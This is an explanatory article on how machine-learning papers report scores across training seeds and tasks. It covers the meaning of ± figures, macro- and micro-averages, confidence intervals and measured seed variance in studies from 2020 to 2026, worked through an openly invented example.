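# Reporting machine-learning results across random seeds: training variance, task differences and macro-averaged benchmarks

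## What goes into one averaged benchmark score?

Machine-learning researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. A method can do well on one benchmark and badly on another, so researchers usually test on several. Training a neural network also involves random choices, so careful researchers train more than once. This produces a grid of scores, which most papers summarize, often as a single mean followed by a ± sign and a second number.

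A typical line in a results table might read "Ours: 72.4 ± 1.1", with a caption explaining that the figures average five tasks, three pretrained models and five random seeds. The line summarizes 75 scores, but it doesn't show whether large tasks counted for more than small ones, or how many models the researchers trained. The meaning of the 1.1 is even less clear. It could be the spread between repeated runs, or the spread between easy and hard tasks. It could also be a standard error, which estimates how far the mean would move if someone repeated the study, or half the width of a confidence interval, a range built to contain the true value in a stated share of repetitions. Each of these would give a different number for the same 75 scores.

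Unlabelled ± figures are common enough that the University of Edinburgh's *Error bars*, a note for machine-learning students, warns about them. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found the same problem in AI companies' charts. Scale AI prints means with an unlabelled ± figure, and its full leaderboard labels the figure only as a "range". A single project can also mix conventions. Tonoy, Ghiasvand and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases*, adapted an image-and-text model to seven datasets with three seeds each. For some summaries, they averaged the seven datasets within each seed and took the spread of the three averages. In the files behind other experiments, they took the spread of all 21 scores at once, which mixes in differences between datasets. They disclose this, and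 in one main table they leave the ± off the average rows for that reason.

Authors submitting to NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, must complete a checklist, reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026). It instructs them to state which factors of variability their error bars capture and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. They may answer "No" if they give a reason, such as the amount of computing required (NeurIPS, 2026).

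### Tasks, items, backbones and cells

A *task* is one dataset and its metric, scored as a unit within a benchmark suite. An *item* is one question or example inside a task. Tasks in the same suite can differ in what their scores mean, and they can also differ greatly in size. The eight tasks in *on'ona* (2026), a study of small language models, range from 1,000 to 14,042 items.

A *backbone* is the pretrained model to which researchers apply a method, and a *cell* is one combination of task and backbone, usually scored under several seeds. *Backpropagated Output Momentum* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests a change to the optimizer, the algorithm that updates a network's weights during training. It uses three language backbones, five tasks and five seeds, which gives fifteen cells and 75 scores for each optimizer. Thirteen of the fifteen cells improved with the new optimizer. On the backbone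 RoBERTa-base, the average rose from 0.7962 to 0.8104. That average combines a correlation coefficient on one task, F1 (a balance of precision and recall) on two, and accuracy on the other two. The average doesn't show how much a single run can matter. On another backbone, DeBERTa-v3-base, one poor run of the old optimizer on one task supplied 44.8% of the new optimizer's margin.

Cells that share a dataset are not independent samples. *ZeroMAG* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, averages 18 cells with equal weight, but they cover only six target datasets, and the backbones are evaluated on the same participants within each dataset.

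Cells can also differ in their number of runs. *PaPaformer* (2025) uses five seeds for most language tasks, but two seeds for one of the largest tasks and a single seed for another, because training on them took too long and their scores had varied little. *DeltaMerge-LowRes* (2026) prints every individual score behind its averages, with a dash wherever the researchers lacked the computing budget for a run. One method has only two of its three scores for Hausa text classification. Such a table is more useful than the average alone because readers can recompute the average from it.

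### What a seed fixes

A *training seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Studies differ in which choices the seed fixes. In Tonoy and colleagues' experiments, it could also determine which few labelled examples the model learned from and how the software cropped and flipped the images.

It also matters which stage of training the seed controls. A language model usually goes through long pretraining, then a shorter stage called *fine-tuning*, which trains it further on data from a particular task. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports averages over seven tasks for fine-tuning seeds 42 and 44, with the pretrained weights held fixed. These two scores give information only about chance variation in fine-tuning, and the paper says explicitly that they are no substitute for a second pretraining run.

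A *decoding seed* fixes the random choices made when a trained model generates its answers. Many language models pick each next word partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on the same questions. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) reports this kind of spread, measured by running one trained model several times on one test set. A caption that mentions "five seeds" could refer to five decoding seeds used with one trained model or to five training seeds, which produce five trained models.

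Setting a seed does not make a run perfectly repeatable. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which can change how the results are rounded. According to the University of Edinburgh note, this alone can change a result as much as a new random start.

### A running example

The following data are invented. Two methods, A and B, use the same backbone on four tasks, and the score is the percentage of items answered correctly. Method A has three training runs on each task, twelve in all.

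| Task | Items | A, seed 1 | A, seed 2 | A, seed 3 | A, mean | B, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 92 | 90 | 91 | 91 | 89 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 70 | 72 | 71 | 71 | 74 |
| 3 | 800 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 51 | 56 |
| 4 | 200 | 31 | 30 | 32 | 31 | 36 |

Method B also has three runs per task, with the same spread between seeds as A. It scores two points lower than A on task 1 and higher than A on every other task.

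The *standard deviation* measures how far individual scores typically lie from their mean. On task 1, A's scores differ from their mean of 91 by 1, −1 and 0 points. The squares of these differences add up to 2. Dividing by 2, which is one less than the number of scores, gives 1, and the square root of that is 1 point. The standard deviation is also 1 point on each of the other three tasks. This is called the *seed standard deviation* of a cell because only the seed changed between the scores.

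Some software divides by the full number of scores by default, which would give 0.82 instead. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) points out that with three runs the two versions differ by a factor of 1.22, so two papers with identical runs could report visibly different spreads. The choice hardly matters when there are many runs.

The *standard error* is the estimated standard deviation of a mean across repetitions of the study. For independent scores, it equals their standard deviation divided by the square root of their number, so for A on task 1 it is 1 divided by √3, or 0.58 points. More seeds shrink the standard error, while the standard deviation settles towards a fixed value. To interpret a standard error, readers need to know what would change between repetitions. Here, each repetition would involve training three new models with three new seeds on the same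 task and scoring them on the same 8,000 items. If each repetition also used new items, the appropriate standard error would be different.

The *macro-average* is the unweighted mean of the task scores. For A it is (91 + 71 + 51 + 31) / 4 = 61.0, and for B it is 63.75. The *micro-average* is the score over all items pooled, so tasks with more items count for more. Averaged over its three runs, A answers 7,280, 710, 408 and 62 items correctly on the four tasks. The total is 8,460 out of 10,000, which gives a micro-average of 84.6%.

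The two averages of the same scores differ by more than 23 points entirely because task 1 holds 80% of the items and is also the easiest. Task sizes are uneven in real suites too. In *on'ona*, the largest task holds about 36% of all items and the smallest under 3%, yet each contributes one eighth of the reported average. Which weighting is right depends on what the average is for.

The terms "macro" and "micro" are ambiguous unless the unit being averaged is known. *GENEB* (2026), a comparison of models for genetic sequences, covers 100 tasks in 13 categories. Its "macro" figure gives every category equal weight, and its "micro" figure is the plain mean over the 100 tasks, which is a macro-average as defined above. In *SELU* (2025), a benchmark for software-engineering text, "micro" refers to a version of F1 calculated within one task by pooling right and wrong labels across all classes.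 A suite can therefore report a macro-average of micro-F1 scores.

### One run per task, or one model for every task

The grid of A's scores could have come out of two quite different experiments.

Method A, as described, has one run per task and seed. For each run, the researcher fine-tunes a fresh copy of the backbone on one task's training data and tests it on that task alone. *skLEP* (2025), a benchmark for the Slovak language, also fine-tunes every model separately on each task's training set, using seeds 12, 42 and 99. The runs labelled "seed 1" on task 1 and task 2 are therefore separate runs on different data.

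Alternatively, the researcher could train one model per seed and test it on all four tasks. This takes three training runs instead of twelve, and the printed table looks the same. Researchers usually test general-purpose language models this way. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) tests a single small model on six tasks and reports the plain mean of the six scores as its headline score. If that one training run happened to go well, all six scores may be too high together, and averaging over tasks does not remove the error. The paper gives no seed-based error bars because there was only one run.

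In the example, A's three seed columns average 60.75, 60.75 and 61.5. Sorting the scores within each row from lowest to highest changes these averages to 60, 61 and 62, but leaves every task mean, every cell's standard deviation and the macro-average of 61.0 unchanged. If each task has separate runs, the two tables are equivalent because the researcher could have numbered the seeds in any order, so the spread between column averages depends partly on arbitrary numbering. If each seed is one model tested on every task, the spread reflects differences between the models. The sorted table would then describe a third model that beats the other two on every task, which the original table does not.

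Calling the seed "only a label" is slightly too strong for some fine-tuning studies. If the software draws the initial weights from the seed before it touches the data, runs on different tasks can start from the same weights. Tonoy and colleagues found some sign of this when they compared separate runs of learned prompts, each built as the product of two matrices. One of the matrices was much more similar across different datasets with the same seed (median overlap 0.86, where 1 means full alignment) than across different seeds on the same dataset (0.41). This similarity probably made little difference to accuracy, since replacing that matrix with a fixed random one reduced accuracy very little. They also caution that equal seed labels do not guarantee equal starting weights across separately launched runs. Still, independence between tasks is an assumption about the code that researchers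 should check.

A very common mixed case is to fine-tune a separate copy of one pretrained model for each task. Each task's score then reflects its own randomness from fine-tuning, but all the scores share the effect of randomness in pretraining, which a new fine-tuning seed doesn't change. The seven-task averages in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* have this structure.

### Where the variation comes from

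Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, divide the sources of variation in a score into those from the model and those from the data. The model sources are the training seed and, for models that generate text, decoding. The data sources are the items, because a test set is one sample of the possible questions, and the tasks, because the designers of a suite could have chosen others. The paper represents the scores as a tree, with one model at the top, its tasks (languages, in this study) on the branches below, and repeated measurements as the leaves. In a study with several backbones, each backbone has its own tree, and the choice of backbone is another source of variation.

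Only two of these sources are visible in A's twelve scores. Scores differ along a row because of the seed, and down a column mostly because of the task. The scores all come from one backbone, so they can't show variation between backbones. If the models choose their words at random, the differences between training seeds also include decoding noise, which can't be separated out from the table alone. The scores don't show the effect of the choice of items either, because every run on a task uses the same ones. Yet task 4 has 200 items, so scores of 30 and 32 differ by only four questions.

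## What does the number after the ± sign measure?

Method A's twelve scores average 61.0 whether a researcher averages over tasks or over seeds first, because every task has the same number of runs. Averaging over tasks first leaves one number per seed (60.75, 60.75 and 61.5), while averaging over seeds first leaves one number per task (91, 71, 51 and 31). The standard deviation is 0.43 for the per-seed averages and 25.8, about sixty times as large, for the per-task averages. A paper could print either one after the ± sign.

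### Six figures from twelve scores

| ± figure | Calculation | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | Standard deviation of the three per-seed macro-averages | How far the macro-average from one new seed would typically fall from its long-run mean |
| 0.25 | 0.43 / √3 | How far the mean of three seeds would typically move if the researcher used three new seeds on the same tasks |
| 1.0 | Mean of the four cells' seed standard deviations | How far one run on one task typically falls from that task's mean |
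| 23.4 | Standard deviation of all twelve scores | A mixture of task differences and seed noise |
| 25.8 | Standard deviation of the four task means | How much the tasks differ from one another |
| 12.9 | 25.8 / √4 | How far the macro-average would typically move with four new tasks of the same kind |

The per-seed averages differ from 61.0 by −0.25, −0.25 and 0.5. Their squares add up to 0.375, half of that is 0.1875, and the square root is 0.43. The task means differ from 61.0 by 30, 10, −10 and −30. Their squares add up to 2,000, a third of that is 667, and the square root is 25.8.

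When a researcher pools all twelve scores, the squared differences from 61.0 add up to 6,008, with 6,000 coming from task differences and 8 from seeds. Dividing the total by 11 and taking the square root gives 23.4. This figure is hard to defend as an error bar because it barely depends on how much scores vary between seeds. If A's seed standard deviation were 5 points on every task instead of 1, the pooled figure would rise only to 23.7. With more seeds, it would settle at about 22.4 rather than approach zero. Someone who took the twelve scores for independent measurements might divide 23.4 by √12 and report 6.7. That is far too large for a repetition with new seeds, and too small for one with new tasks because three runs on the same task count as only one task.

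The other figures are all legitimate, but for different readers. Someone who plans to train method A once, for one task, needs the 1.0. To show how reliable a training method is, the University of Edinburgh note recommends the standard deviation between trained models rather than the standard error, because the standard deviation indicates how far a future run will typically land from the average. In the example, it is 0.43 for the whole suite. The standard error of 0.25 suits a claim about A's average over many possible seeds. The 12.9 makes sense only if the four tasks represent a wider population of tasks.

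### A confidence interval has the same ambiguity

Even a figure labelled "95% confidence interval" depends on which standard error was used, because the usual interval extends on each side of the mean by a standard error times a multiplier. The multiplier is about 2 when there are many repetitions and larger when there are few, because the standard deviation is then a rough estimate. Student's t distribution, the standard correction, gives 4.30 for three scores and 3.18 for four. Method A's result is therefore 61.0 ± 1.1 if the repeated unit is the seed, and 61.0 ± 41 if it is the task.

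The ±41 interval reaches 102%, but accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The author checklist reproduced in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) warns against symmetric error bars that extend beyond the possible range. It also asks authors to explain how they calculated the bars, for instance with a formula or by bootstrap (resampling the scores at random), and to say so if a bar shows just one standard deviation or standard error.

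In *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces*, Ma, Nabati and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play video games and plotted several results as means with 95% confidence intervals. One caption describes scores averaged over four tasks with three seeds each, the same layout as A's grid, but does not state the repeated unit. In A's grid, the interval is ±1.1 if the unit is the seed, ±41 if it is the task, and ±15 if all twelve scores are treated as separate. The ambiguity comes from averaging over games. Their table for a set of simpler games gives each game its own interval and states that it is based on 20 training seeds.

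### Three language-model papers

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six language models on 46 tasks in four domains. It reports mean accuracies of 0.84 ± 0.06 for language, 0.85 ± 0.08 for formal tasks, 0.81 ± 0.08 for physics and 0.83 ± 0.07 for social tasks, but does not define the ± in that sentence. The ± is plausibly a spread across the tasks in a domain, across the six models, or across all model-task pairs. It is unlikely to reflect training seeds, because the study used models that were already trained, or decoding seeds, because it scored the models by the probabilities they assigned to fixed answers.

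The paper uses the averages to show that accuracy is roughly balanced across domains, and it is reasonable to report a spread across tasks or models with them. But the 0.06 could be very different from the uncertainty of the 0.84. One model also covers only 35 of the 46 tasks. If the averages leave out the missing model-task combinations, the order of averaging can change both the mean and the spread.

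The ± can also come from the evaluation software. In *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table*, Bochkov (2026) trained three versions of a language model with three seeds each. For perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, the paper reports the relative range across seeds (the highest value minus the lowest, divided by the mean), which is 4.5% to 4.8% for the three versions. For public benchmarks, Bochkov tested one released model of each version and reported the software's ± figures, such as 18.40 ± 1.73 on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The paper cautions that these figures do not measure variation between training seeds, but it does not give the formula behind them.

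OpenBookQA has 500 test questions, and a score of 18.4% on 500 independent questions has a standard error of √(0.184 × 0.816 / 500), or 1.73 percentage points. The ± is therefore almost certainly item sampling error, which doesn't measure how much the score would vary between training runs. The four seed numbers in the evaluation settings control random choices in the testing software and don't correspond to four trained models.

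A complete label can be short. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) states that its retraining results are macro-averages over 12 combinations of dataset and error type, and that the ± is the sample standard deviation across three training seeds, "not the standard error of the mean". One entry reads 0.1887 ± 0.0057. The standard error for the same three runs would be 0.0033, and without the label readers could not tell which of the two measures the paper had reported.

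### Why seed noise shrinks in a macro-average

A's seed standard deviation is 1 point on each task but 0.43 points for the macro-average, because a lucky run on one task can offset an unlucky run on another.

Suppose that changing the seed shifts the score on each of K tasks by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and that the shifts on any two tasks have correlation ρ. The *variance* is the square of the standard deviation. The variance of the sum of the K shifts has two parts: σ² for each task, which makes Kσ², and ρσ² for each ordered pair of different tasks, which makes K(K − 1)ρσ². The macro-average is the sum divided by K, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by K²:

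variance of the macro-average = σ² × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

seed standard deviation of the macro-average = σ × √((1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K)

With four tasks and σ = 1 point, the standard deviation of the average is √(1/4) = 0.50 points if the shifts are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and √(2.5/4) ≈ 0.79 points if ρ = 0.5. If the shifts are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), it is 1 point, the same as for a single task.

Correlation also limits how much adding tasks can reduce the figure. A suite of 100 tasks would bring it down to 0.10 points if ρ = 0, but if ρ = 0.5, no number of tasks brings it below σ√ρ, which is 0.71 points. The correlation is close to zero when a study fine-tunes a separate model for every task, and often positive when it tests one model per seed on every task.

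A small ± on a macro-average is weak evidence that the individual task scores are stable. If the tasks' scores shift between seeds in uncorrelated ways, ±0.5 could come from 4 tasks that each vary by 1 point or from 100 tasks that each vary by 5 points.

### A steadier estimate when the runs are independent

If A's twelve runs are independent, the per-seed averages waste information. Their standard deviation depends on how the researcher happened to number the seeds. The 0.43 is one value in a range that can go as low as 0 and reaches 1.0 in the sorted table from the previous section.

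A better method sets ρ to zero and combines the tasks' own seed standard deviations, s₁ to s_K:

seed standard deviation of the macro-average = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_K²) / K

For A this is √4 / 4, or 0.50, and it no longer depends on the numbering. Across all possible numberings, the squared standard deviation of the per-seed averages has a mean of exactly 0.25, which is 0.50 squared.

The estimate is also steadier because it has more *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent pieces of information about the spread. Three scores on one task give two, because their mean is calculated from the same scores. Four tasks give eight, while the three per-seed averages give only two. The standard error of A's macro-average rises slightly, from 0.25 to 0.50/√3 = 0.29, but the multiplier for a 95% interval falls from 4.30 to 2.31, so the interval narrows from ±1.1 to ±0.7 with no extra training.

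The method fails when the researcher trains one model per seed and tests it on every task. For the sorted table it would still give 0.50, although the standard deviation of the three models' averages is 1.0. With one model per seed, the number after the ± sign should be calculated from the per-seed averages, even though three seeds leave only two degrees of freedom.

Tonoy and colleagues report enough detail to apply the formula to real scores. With 16 labelled examples per class, one of their compact learned prompts averages 80.08% over seven image datasets. The dataset means range from 40.46% for aircraft types to 96.20% for flowers, with a standard deviation of 20.0. The standard deviation of the seven-dataset average across seeds is 0.23 if the runs are independent, and 0.47 if the seed's effects on the datasets are perfectly correlated. A full-size prompt averages 80.56%, an advantage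 of about half a point that looks meaningless beside ±20.0 but is large enough beside ±0.23 to be worth testing properly.

The formula assumes that the tasks are about equally noisy, which is not true of their data. Seven datasets with three seeds each should supply 14 degrees of freedom, but one dataset, UCF101, has a seed standard deviation of 1.32 and contributes 69% of the summed variance. The Welch–Satterthwaite approximation, a standard adjustment for unequal variances, leaves only about 4. The full count of 8 for method A relies on the same assumption.

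### How little three seeds reveal about the spread

A standard deviation from three seeds is a very rough estimate. If the scores are normally distributed, the sum of their squared differences from the sample mean, divided by the true variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and lies between 0.0506 and 7.38 in 95% of studies. The sum of squares equals twice the squared estimate, so the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from √(2/7.38) ≈ 0.52 to √(2/0.0506) ≈ 6.3 times the estimate. For A's estimate of 0.43, the interval is 0.23 to 2.7 points.

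| Scores | Degrees of freedom | Lower limit (× estimate) | Upper limit (× estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seeds | 2 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 seeds | 4 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 3 seeds on each of 4 tasks, independent runs | 8 | 0.68 | 1.9 |
| 10 seeds | 9 | 0.69 | 1.8 |

Under the same assumption, the standard deviation estimated from three seeds is too small 63% of the time and less than half the true value 22% of the time. Estimates from real training runs can be worse, because an occasional failed run makes the scores far from normal, and three seeds will usually miss it.

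A smaller ± is poor evidence that one method is more stable than another. With three seeds per method, the standard F test for comparing two variances detects a difference at the 5% level only if one standard deviation is more than 6.2 times the other.

### GlucoPRISM: a standard deviation that more than tripled

In *GlucoPRISM*, Dukre, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) built a model that turns a day of readings from a wearable glucose sensor into features for predicting outcomes such as diabetes risk. They pretrained it with three seeds and tested each model on the same 14 cells, each a combination of a prediction task and a patient group. The score is AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks people with a condition above people without it (50 is chance and 100 is perfect). Because each seed produces one model that is tested on all 14 cells, the number after the ± sign should be calculated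 from the per-seed averages.

An appendix gives two standard deviations across seeds, 1.56 points within a single cell and 0.15 points for the average over the 14 cells (68.01). The paper reports the 0.15 with its headline averages and attributes the roughly tenfold difference to noise that partly cancels between cells.

Cancellation accounts for only part of the gap. With uncorrelated shifts of equal size, the formula gives 1.56/√14, or 0.42, a 3.7-fold reduction. Reaching 0.15 would require a correlation of about −0.067 between the shifts, close to the minimum of −0.077 for 14 cells. That would be strange for cells that share a pretrained model. Chance is a simpler explanation. If the true value were 0.42, three seeds would give 0.15 or less about one time in eight, and the 95% interval around 0.15 runs from 0.08 to 0.94.

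Dukre and colleagues also trained three more models, and the results support that explanation. With six seeds, the mean rose to 68.44 and the standard deviation to 0.53. The three additional models must have averaged about 68.9, and the best scored 69.2, eight of the original standard deviations above the original mean. They describe the wider spread as expected from three more draws from the same distribution. However, six draws give a standard deviation only about 7% larger than three draws do, on average, so an increase from 0.15 to 0.53 suggests the first estimate was much too low.

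Using six GlucoPRISM seeds instead of three also changes the comparison with GlucoFM, the earlier model on which GlucoPRISM builds. GlucoFM's average has a standard deviation of 1.1 over three seeds. This is about seven times GlucoPRISM's standard deviation over three seeds, and the F test finds a difference. With six GlucoPRISM seeds, the ratio falls to about two and the test no longer finds a difference. The researchers used only the three seeds the models share for their main comparisons. This is a fair way to compare the means, but the ±0.15 makes GlucoPRISM's average look far more repeatable than its six runs indicate.

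## How much do scores change when only the training seed changes?

When training is stable and the test set is large, changing the training seed usually moves a score by a few tenths of a percentage point. When researchers fine-tune a large model on a few thousand examples, the standard deviation across seeds on a single task can exceed 10 points, mainly because some runs fail outright. Method A's standard deviation of 1 point lies between these cases, though real tasks rarely all have the same standard deviation, as they do for Method A.

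### How a seed changes the trained model

In fine-tuning, the seed often sets the initial weights of only a new final layer, because the rest come from pretraining. The seed also sets the order of the data and usually controls *dropout*, which switches off a random part of the network at each step. For image models, it usually controls *augmentation* too, such as random crops and distorted colours.

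Each of these choices alters the early updates slightly, and every later update depends on the earlier ones, so the runs diverge. Summers and Dinneen found in 2021 that changing one bit in the initial weights produced as much disagreement between two runs as changing every source of randomness. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, repeated their study and agreed that this extreme sensitivity matters more than any particular source of randomness.

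The rounding differences on graphics processors are therefore enough to start the drift even when the seed is fixed. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in *Randomness in Neural Network Training* by training image classifiers in three ways: with new seeds on ordinary hardware, with new seeds and fully repeatable arithmetic, and with a fixed seed on ordinary hardware. For ResNet-50, a standard network, on the large ImageNet collection, accuracy was about 76.6% in all three cases. Pairs of runs with the same seed disagreed on 14.68% of test images, and pairs with different seeds and repeatable arithmetic disagreed on 14.89%, so removing one source of randomness hardly reduced the disagreement.

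Repeatable arithmetic also increased computation time by 1% to 85% for ten common networks on one type of processor. It is useful for finding bugs, but a repeatable run is still one draw from the distribution of possible runs.

### Measurements from 2020 to 2024

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large, an early language model with 340 million weights, on four tasks. They ran the fine-tuning 2,100 times in total, changing only the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the data.

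| Task | Training examples | Validation items | Seed standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 3,700 | 409 | 6.1 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2,500 | 277 | 6.9 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 8,600 | 1,043 | 10.1 |
| SST (sentiment) | 67,000 | 873 | 0.28 |

On the three small datasets, some runs diverged partway through training and ended near the score of a model that always gives the most common answer. The MRPC and RTE scores therefore form two clusters, and a standard deviation of 6 or 7 points reflects the distance between the clusters more than the spread within either.

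Dodge and colleagues combined every initialization with every data order, using 25 of each on the small datasets, so their effects can be separated. On MRPC, holding the initial weights fixed lowered the standard deviation only from 6.1 to 5.8 points, and holding the data order fixed lowered it to 5.9. Initial weights alone account for at most about 10% of the variance, and data order alone for about 6%. Most of the rest comes from an interaction between the two, in which an initialization that fails with one data order succeeds with another.

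They also found that some initializations did well on every task. One was the best of its set on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST. Using the same seed across tasks could therefore raise the correlation ρ in the formula for a macro-average, because fine-tuning runs that share a seed may share initial weights. The effect should be weak, since initial weights alone explain about a tenth of the variance on MRPC and RTE and at most about a fifth on CoLA.

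In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared the seed with other sources of variation. Their five case studies covered image classification, image segmentation, two language tasks with BERT, and a small network that predicts whether protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source, they reran training 200 times while holding the others fixed. Resampling the data, so that each run trained and tested on different examples, produced the most variance. Changing the initial weights usually produced less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order. Less than half the variance can still be up to 71% of the standard deviation, so the effect of initialization was far from negligible.

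They also repeated the automatic search for training settings, such as the learning rate, 20 times per search method. On average, this added as much variance as the initial weights. A table of results from five seeds normally does not include this variance, because researchers choose the settings once and reuse them for every seed.

Pretraining takes much more compute to repeat. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten language models with 7 billion weights, each on 210 billion tokens (word fragments). They used the same data in the same order for every model and changed only the initial weights. The standard deviations below are averages over 21 stages of training.

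| Benchmark | Items | Final mean score | Seed standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 |
| MMLU (exam questions), answer by letter | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 |
| MMLU, answer by text | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 |

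### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, published pretraining runs at five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds at each size. Their seeds changed the data order as well as the initial weights. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. The two exceptions were both among the ten largest models, and both runs had shown sudden spikes in training error. A study with three seeds at that size would have missed both bad runs 47% of the time.

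Individual answers varied more between runs than accuracy did, so models with similar scores got partly different questions right. The researchers measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for identical answers. Kappa rose to about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from the language-understanding suites GLUE and SuperGLUE. Their "variance" column reports standard deviations, calculated by dividing by five rather than four. These range from 0.07 points on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same, to 18.22 on the SuperGLUE version of RTE. On BoolQ, which has yes/no questions, the standard deviation was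 only 0.24 points, yet two runs gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions. Almost exactly as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. No seed, including the popular 42, was consistently best across tasks.

Failed runs almost certainly caused the standard deviation of 18.22. The mean on that task was 69.6%, while the GLUE version of RTE averaged 84.0%. Suppose three of the five runs scored 84.5% and the other two always gave the less common of RTE's two answers, which is correct for 47.3% of the validation items. The five scores would then have a mean of 69.6 and a standard deviation of 18.2, matching the published figures, even though no run scored close to the mean.

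Yuan and Zobel (2025) found larger spreads in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*. They trained nine kinds of model with 100 seeds each on sentiment analysis, fake-news detection and BoolQ, though not every model on every task. Scores for support vector machines, logistic regression and naive Bayes barely changed with the seed, while those for the neural language models changed a great deal. The abstract reports a standard deviation of F1 above 0.075 (7.5 points) in 9 of 11 cases, but the tables show eight above that level and a ninth at 0.073. The highest standard deviation was 0.210.

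These results probably reflect the training settings more than the models. Yuan and Zobel deliberately used common settings instead of tuning them for each model. Their RoBERTa averaged 64% accuracy on BoolQ with a standard deviation of 6.0 points, while Zhou and colleagues' larger RoBERTa averaged 85% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points. A model that always answered "yes" would score about 60%, so many of Yuan and Zobel's runs apparently learned very little. The standard deviation across seeds depends on the whole training procedure, so a value copied from another paper that uses the same dataset can be wrong by a factor of 25.

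The spread across seeds also depends on the metric. On fake news, BERT's standard deviation was 0.9 points for accuracy, 4.2 for F1 and 16.3 for precision. Accuracy hardly changes when a model stops predicting a rare class, but a metric that weights all classes equally can change sharply.

The most recent measurement is in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, where Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a much larger model, with 36 billion weights, to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The 7.7-point range was larger than every difference between datasets and training recipes that they had been trying to explain, and they withdrew five conclusions.

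They describe training variance as roughly twice the benchmark's item sampling error of ±3.4 points, but don't say which measure of training variance they mean. The range across seeds is 2.3 times 3.4 points, but a range isn't comparable to a ± figure. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across seeds is about 2.5 times that. Because this standard deviation is estimated from only three seeds, the true ratio could plausibly be as low as 1.3.

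Most of the drop in the second run came from logic, where the model scored 35.6, against 56.2 in the first run. If the headline score gives mathematics, common sense and logic equal weight, logic accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points lost. The model also left out the requested answer line on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% in the other runs, so some of the loss reflects formatting rather than reasoning. Other behaviour barely changed across runs. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words.

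### Why some tasks are noisier than others

Dodge and colleagues' results suggest that small training sets make failed runs more likely. Their largest dataset, SST, had eight times as many training examples as the next largest and a seed standard deviation at least 20 times smaller than the others. But size alone is a poor predictor. Across Zhou and colleagues' 13 tasks, the correlation between training-set size and seed standard deviation was only −0.25. MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task with a relatively large training set, still had a standard deviation of 12.2 points.

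Small test sets also add noise. One changed answer moves the score by a full point on COPA but by only 0.01 points on HellaSwag. The formula for the macro-average applies here with items in place of tasks. If answers to different items change independently between seeds, the standard deviation of the score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items. Scores for individual classes within a benchmark are noisier too. For one of Zhuang and colleagues' networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the noisiest class had a standard deviation 23 times that of overall accuracy. Each class has 100 of the 10,000 test images, which would account for a factor of about ten.

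Accuracy near chance is harder to interpret. A score between 0 and 1 with mean p can have a standard deviation of at most √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 0.5, so an item that the model almost always gets wrong can vary only a little. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, using eight seeds of the 410-million-weight PolyPythias model at ten stages of training. They calculated each item's standard deviation across seeds, then divided it by √(p(1 − p)) to correct for the level of the score.

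| Benchmark | Median item score | Median seed standard deviation per item | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.161 | 0.071 | 0.198 |
| HellaSwag | 0.512 | 0.261 | 0.615 |

The small model is near chance on MMLU, which makes its scores there look less noisy than they otherwise would. This explains only part of the gap with HellaSwag, which is 3.7 times as noisy as MMLU before the correction and 3.1 times as noisy after it.

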